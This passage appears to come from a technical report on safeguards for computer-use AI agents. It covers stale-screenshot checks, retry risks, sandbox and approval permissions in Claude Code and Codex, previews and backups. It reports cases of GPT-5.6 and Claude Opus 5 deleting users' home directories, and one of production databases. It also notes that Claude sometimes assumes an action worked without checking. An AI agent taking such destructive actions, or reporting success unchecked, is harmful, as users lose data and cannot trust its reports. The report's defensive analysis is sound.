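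HCU can detect some changes, no matter who made them. Before a mouse click, it compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot. Before an AX action, it checks that the control is still the same one. If the user opens a window over the spreadsheet, HCU blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. But if the user types a new price into a cell, the windows haven't moved and the cell is still the same control, so the agent's next action would probably pass either check.

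After an AX action, HCU can also report what has changed in the window. It compares the window with the last suitable observation the model received, not with its state just before the action. If the user edits another cell between that observation and the action, the edit can appear in the report alongside the agent's own change. HCU's base policy requires the agent to preserve unrelated data but has no specific rule for user edits during a task.

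An agent can often recognize another person's edit if it remembers the value before its own change and the value it wrote. Suppose a script changes a price from 100 to 120, and the agent reads the saved file again later:

| Price now in the file | Likely explanation | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | the script's edit is intact | continue |
| 100 | something restored the old price, perhaps Calc saving its older copy | find out what saved the file before writing again |
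| 130 | someone or something else changed the price | leave it alone and ask or report it |

An agent that remembers only the original price would see a change from 100 to 130 and might assume that its own script had set the wrong price. It would then "correct" the price to 120 and erase the user's edit.

The method can't rule out that the user deliberately restored the price to 100, or that a value of 120 is the user's own entry. It also can't detect an edit that exists only in Calc's unsaved copy, so the agent has to read the value from Calc as well as from the file.

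### A possible replacement for the warning

The following instruction for a reviewer is the author's own draft, and nobody has tested it:

Code may have changed files or restarted applications, and an unexpected change can be correct or wrong. A reviewer should first look in the log for the action that made the change. If no logged action explains it, the reviewer should assume that the user or another program made it, and report it without advising anyone to undo or overwrite it. The reviewer should then compare the saved result with the expected result recorded before the edit, and check that the items that had to stay the same did. If no expected result was recorded, the reviewer should request one based on the original data, not the edited file. The answer is "consistent" if both checks pass and "error" if either fails, in which case the reviewer should name the difference. If evidence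 is missing, the answer is "not known", and the reviewer should name the read-only check that would supply it. An open window that may show old data is not evidence of an error.

In the hidden-rows case, the reviewer would find the script in the log and answer "not known" until the agent had inspected the saved file, so the agent would have no reason to hide the rows by hand. In the log example, the reviewer would answer "error" because there were 48 rows instead of the expected 61, leaving 13 missing entries to look for. The user's price of 130 would stay in place.

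The wording would achieve little in Agent S3 without changes to the harness. The reviewer would need the code agent's log, the expected result and the list of things to preserve, and another part of the system would have to run the checks it requests. The draft also lets the reviewer suggest specific actions, which Agent S3 forbids, but only checks that change nothing.

A fair test would include correct edits that look alarming and damaged files that look plausible, and would count the reviewer's mistakes on each. OSWorld's overall score doesn't show these two kinds of mistake separately. The test should also track how often the reviewer answers "not known", since a reviewer that always gave that answer would never make either mistake but would keep the agent checking until it ran out of steps.

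## Checks, permissions and backups that limit damage

A reflection prompt or a rule about open documents protects a user's files only if the model follows it. Software around the model can enforce some limits whatever the model decides. It can block a click planned from an outdated screenshot, keep a script out of certain folders, or back up a file before an edit.

### How HCU checks an action before sending it

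As mentioned earlier, HCU checks the live desktop before it sends any input. For an action $a$, the rule that Wang and colleagues describe comes down to this condition:

$$\text{send } a \text{ only if} \quad \begin{cases} t \neq \bot \ \text{ and } \ \text{CanExecute}(a, t) & \text{for an AX action} \\ F \neq \bot \ \text{ and } \ L_{\text{now}} = L_F & \text{for a mouse action at screen coordinates} \end{cases}$$

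Here $t$ is the control the agent named, as HCU finds it on the live desktop, and $\bot$ means HCU finds no such control. $F$ is the last screenshot, $L_F$ is the arrangement of windows when HCU took it, and $L_{\text{now}}$ is the current arrangement.

For the AX check, HCU ties each reference to one particular control when it reads the window. A label isn't enough to identify a control, because several controls may share one and an application may destroy a control and create another in its place. If the original control is gone or another has replaced it, HCU rejects the action instead of substituting a button with a similar name. For example, suppose a web shop's order list has a Delete button beside every order, and the list reloads in a different sequence. An agent that remembered only "the third Delete button" would remove the wrong order.

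For a mouse action, HCU compares the desktop size, the visible windows and their stacking order, the active window, and the windows at the point where the agent would click.

In a run that Wang and colleagues recorded in Writer, LibreOffice's word processor, GPT-5.4 planned a group of mouse and keyboard actions from a screenshot that no longer matched the desktop. HCU rejected the group before sending any of it and returned a current screenshot. The model worked out new coordinates and tried again, and HCU sent all seven actions. The mistake added one call, but without the check, HCU would have sent the clicks to the outdated coordinates.

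Comparing windows can also block a click that would have been fine, for example after a harmless notification has opened in a corner. The agent then has to look at the screen again, which is usually a much smaller problem than clicking in the wrong window.

Rejections like these are uncommon. In the 1,083 OSWorld runs of GPT-5.4 with the complete interface, 88 of 10,783 AX and GUI calls (0.8%) failed because the agent was relying on something that had gone out of date, or about one call for every 12 runs. Wang and colleagues didn't run HCU with the guards switched off, so it isn't known how many of the 88 would have done harm.

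### Whether to send it again

After a failed call, the agent needs to know whether any input reached the application. HCU's error codes distinguish several cases:

| Code | What has happened | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `gui_frame_stale` | HCU blocked the mouse input and sent nothing | choose new coordinates from the returned screenshot |
| `stale_ref` | HCU blocked this AX action, though earlier steps in the same call may have run | get a new reference and send only what remains |
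| `window_changed` | the group of actions stopped partway, and the result gives the number completed | read the new state and send only what remains |
| `wait_timeout` | every step before the wait ran, and none after it did | read the new state and revise the plan |
| `effect_unknown` | the input may have reached the application | inspect the application before any retry |

If HCU sent nothing, trying again with corrected information is safe. If the effect is unknown, a retry may apply the change a second time. Suppose the agent runs a command in an application that raises a price of 100 by 20%, and the result comes back as `effect_unknown`. If the first attempt worked and the agent repeats it, the price becomes 144. Typing 120 into the cell carries no such risk:

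$$f(x) = 1.2x: \; f(f(100)) = 144 \qquad\qquad g(x) = 120: \; g(g(100)) = 120$$

An agent can often choose the second form by working out the final value before it acts, but it can't do this for every action. Clicking "Place order" twice may create two orders, and clicking a checkbox twice returns it to its original state.

A timeout is easy to misread in the same way. If the agent clicks "Place order" and the confirmation number doesn't appear in time, the click has still happened, and the server may only be slow. Resending the whole group would click the button again.

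HCU's results can include a field that marks a request as unsafe to repeat, but the skill only instructs the model to obey it. HCU itself enforces a stop in one uncertain case, when it fails while moving the pointer or changing the focus and the operating system may still carry out a queued request. It then ends all desktop automation, because input sent later could mix with input that arrives late.

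Developers who build their own harness have to keep track of which actions ran themselves. Anthropic's guide for these developers, *Computer use tool*, explains that Claude can return several actions in one response. The developer's program should run them in order and stop at the first failure. It must then return a result for every action, including a fixed sentence beginning "Not executed" for each one it skipped. Anthropic's service rejects the next request if any result is missing, but the accuracy of the results depends on the developer's program.

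When a click goes through, the tool may return only "OK", which isn't evidence that anything changed. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after each step.

### Why the guards don't cover the shell

HCU's guards can catch a click that the agent planned for a dialog if a script has since closed that dialog. But they can't detect a script's edit to a workbook on disk, because the edit doesn't move any window or replace any control.

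They can't stop the script either, because the shell belongs to the harness and its commands don't pass through HCU. So within HCU, only written instructions keep the agent from editing a file that an application has open or sending clicks and keystrokes from the shell.

Excel on Windows normally locks an open workbook, but LibreOffice's lock file on Linux doesn't stop a Python script from changing the workbook. A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that a program can reach, can block a script from writing to certain folders. But it doesn't normally check whether a file is open, and the workbook that the user wants changed will usually be in a folder the agent can write to.

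A harness could add a check for open documents, but reading the command wouldn't be enough, because a command such as `python update_prices.py` doesn't show which files the program will write. The check would have to run when the program tries to write a file, look for a lock file beside it, and pause for a decision if it finds one. It would still miss documents open in applications that don't create lock files.

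Codex checks the text of shell commands and also limits network access at a lower level. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own rules for shell commands, which let common harmless ones run without approval and can block specific dangerous ones or require approval for them. One rule matches commands that begin by viewing or listing proposed code changes on GitHub. According to OpenAI, the network limits also apply to scripts and to any further programs that a command starts, so they don't depend on what the command looks like.

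### What approving an application permits

A user who allows an agent to control Calc on the screen has made no decision about what its scripts may do. Both Anthropic and OpenAI treat the two separately:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user approves for screen control | each application, for the current session | each application |
| What remains restricted on the screen | Claude can only view browsers and trading platforms, and can only click in terminals and code editors | Codex can't see or operate applications that the user hasn't allowed |
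| What limits the shell | a sandbox for Bash, which isolates files and network access | the sandbox and approval settings of the current conversation |

To protect a workbook, the user has to restrict both Calc and the shell. If the user only refuses access to Calc, a script may still be able to change the workbook. If the user allows Calc but gives the shell read-only access, the agent can still overwrite the workbook by clicking Save.

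In Anthropic's Claude Code, when Claude asks to control a terminal or a code editor, the prompt warns that approval is "Equivalent to shell access". For Finder, the Mac's file manager, the prompt warns that it can read or write any file. These warnings show the user that some applications can affect much more than what is in their own windows, but they don't block anything.

Claude Code also hides other applications while it works and lets only one session control the screen at a time. If a second session tries to take control, it gets an error. This lock covers screen control, so it presumably doesn't stop the second session from running a script on a document that the first is editing.

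Cowork blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications by default, and the user can add others to a blocklist. But "no sandbox" separates Claude from the applications it may use, and an action in one can affect another. For example, Anthropic says a link in an email may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. The software can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't stop the link from opening.

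OpenAI states that when Codex uses the screen, its file reads, file edits and shell commands still follow the sandbox and approval settings. The default permissions mode applies a sandbox automatically, and OpenAI says the benefit is relying on "enforced limits" and not just on the agent's intentions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex asks before it edits files outside the workspace (the folder it has been given to work in) or runs a command that needs the network.

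The sandbox permits ordinary edits inside the workspace without the user having to confirm each one. It would stop a script from deleting the user's photographs in another folder, but not from entering a wrong price in the workbook the script is allowed to edit.

### Two cases of deleted home directories

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files while running in Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". He said the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with both the sandbox and automatic review turned off.

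The model tried to change `HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

A shell can produce this kind of error even when it works correctly. Suppose one command sets `HOME` to a temporary folder, and a later command deletes the folder that `HOME` points to. If the harness runs each command in a new process, as OS-Helix does, the first setting is lost before the second command runs. `HOME` then points to the user's own folder again, and the second command deletes that instead. This is an illustration, and OpenAI hasn't said it was the exact sequence.

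The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode. The company planned extra safeguards and clearer advice about safer permission settings. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, developers had also seen the model delete entire production databases, which OpenAI's explanation of a mistake about a home directory wouldn't obviously cover.

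In the second case, Claude Opus 5 wrongly treated a developer's home directory as a temporary backup and deleted it during an attempt to undo an error, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. This is a press report about one user, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's account of its own product.

Sottiaux's explanation doesn't mention screen control, and both mistakes could have happened without it. They are therefore evidence about the risk of giving an agent a shell, but they don't show that letting it click as well makes file loss more likely. HCU's guards wouldn't have helped with either mistake, because commands like these don't pass through them.

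Both companies had already tried to reduce the risk through training. OpenAI lists destroying data as a risk of coding agents in its system card for an earlier model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, and addresses it with safety training. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky operations, including modifying or deleting files, but warns that this training can fail. The default sandbox is more relevant to the OpenAI deletions, because a home directory normally lies outside the workspace and Codex would have had to ask before deleting it.

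### Looking at the exact files first

HCU's base policy requires a preview before the agent deletes a folder with its contents, moves or overwrites files, or changes permissions. For the preview, the agent has to work out the full path of each target and look at what is there. Like the rule about open documents, this requirement exists only as text.

The full path matters because a short name can refer to different locations at different times. In the `HOME` example, the agent expected a temporary folder with three files, but a preview would have shown something like `/home/ana`, with thousands of personal files. The agent, or a program that compared the path with a list of protected folders, could have stopped at that point.

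A preview helps most if the agent then deletes only the files on the list it inspected. Suppose the user asks the agent to remove old exports, and the agent finds 12 files whose names begin with "export". If it then deletes everything that matches "export", it will also delete any matching file the user has saved in the meantime. Deleting the 12 listed files by their full paths avoids this.

OpenAI may since have moved part of this check into software. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a short news item that cites The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. That would be a stronger safeguard than a written rule, but verifying a path can't show that the user wanted the files deleted.

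Overwriting a file needs a different preview, because the path may be right but the new contents wrong. A script can save its result under a temporary name, compare it with the original, and replace the original only if the differences are expected. For the workbook with 4,000 orders, this comparison could catch the missing chart title if it covers the charts. The script still has to wait until Calc has saved and closed its copy before replacing the original.

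### What copies and snapshots restore

A copy made before an edit lets the user recover from an error that every check missed. The copy is much safer on another disk or in a folder that the agent can't write to, because an agent that deletes the home directory also deletes any backup inside it.

A copy of the workbook file on disk also lacks any edits that haven't been saved in Calc, so the agent should normally make the copy after saving. If the user may only be trying out prices, it should copy the file before and after saving.

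Removing a backup is also a deletion, and in the Claude Opus 5 case the model treated what it was removing as a backup. HCU's policy limits cleanup to temporary items that the agent created and that affect the result. An old copy of a workbook rarely affects the result, so the agent can leave it for the user to remove.

A snapshot of a virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software, records the state of the whole machine. Restoring the snapshot brings back files, settings and installed programs together. If the snapshot includes the machine's memory, it can also bring back a document that was open but unsaved.

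Restoring a snapshot undoes good changes along with bad ones. Suppose the user takes a snapshot at 10:00 and writes a report until 10:20, and the agent damages a workbook at 10:30. Going back to the snapshot repairs the workbook but loses the report. Restoring only the workbook from a separate copy would keep the report.

Documentation for developers often assumes that the agent runs on an isolated machine. Microsoft's *Computer use* calls for a virtual machine or sandbox and warns against running the tool on a computer with access to sensitive data. Anthropic's developer guide also calls for a sandboxed environment, and its sample version runs the desktop and applications inside a container, an isolated space for programs. Cowork and Claude Code, by contrast, can control the user's everyday desktop.

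Research systems usually run in isolated environments. Yang and colleagues trained OS-Helix in more than a hundred Ubuntu sandboxes, with desktops they could rebuild with the same applications and files. If an agent deletes a folder there, only that attempt is lost. Such runs can show how often an agent completes a task, but the score alone doesn't measure how much a user would have lost when it failed.

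### Actions that nothing can take back

Restoring a backup or snapshot cannot recall an email that an agent has sent or withdraw a form that another organisation's server has accepted, though that organisation may offer a way to cancel the form. Any preview or other check therefore has to happen before the agent sends the email or submits the form.

If developers want a person to confirm important actions, Anthropic advises asking before each action, not once per model response. A single response can contain every step needed to open, write and send a message, so confirming afterwards is too late.

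Codex can ask for approval when a connected service labels one of its functions as having side effects, and it always asks when the label is "destructive". Sending an email has a side effect, but the builder of a mail connector might not label it destructive, so Codex might send one without asking. HCU's policy adds another written instruction, to inspect outgoing material for passwords and other secrets.

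Restoring a computer from a snapshot can cause an agent to send the same message twice. If an agent sends an invoice at 10:15 and the user then restores a snapshot from 10:00, the customer still has the invoice, but the restored machine may have no record of it. When the agent resumes the task, it could send the invoice again. Sent messages therefore have to be recorded somewhere that restoring the snapshot doesn't overwrite, such as the mail server's Sent folder, and the agent should check that record before continuing.
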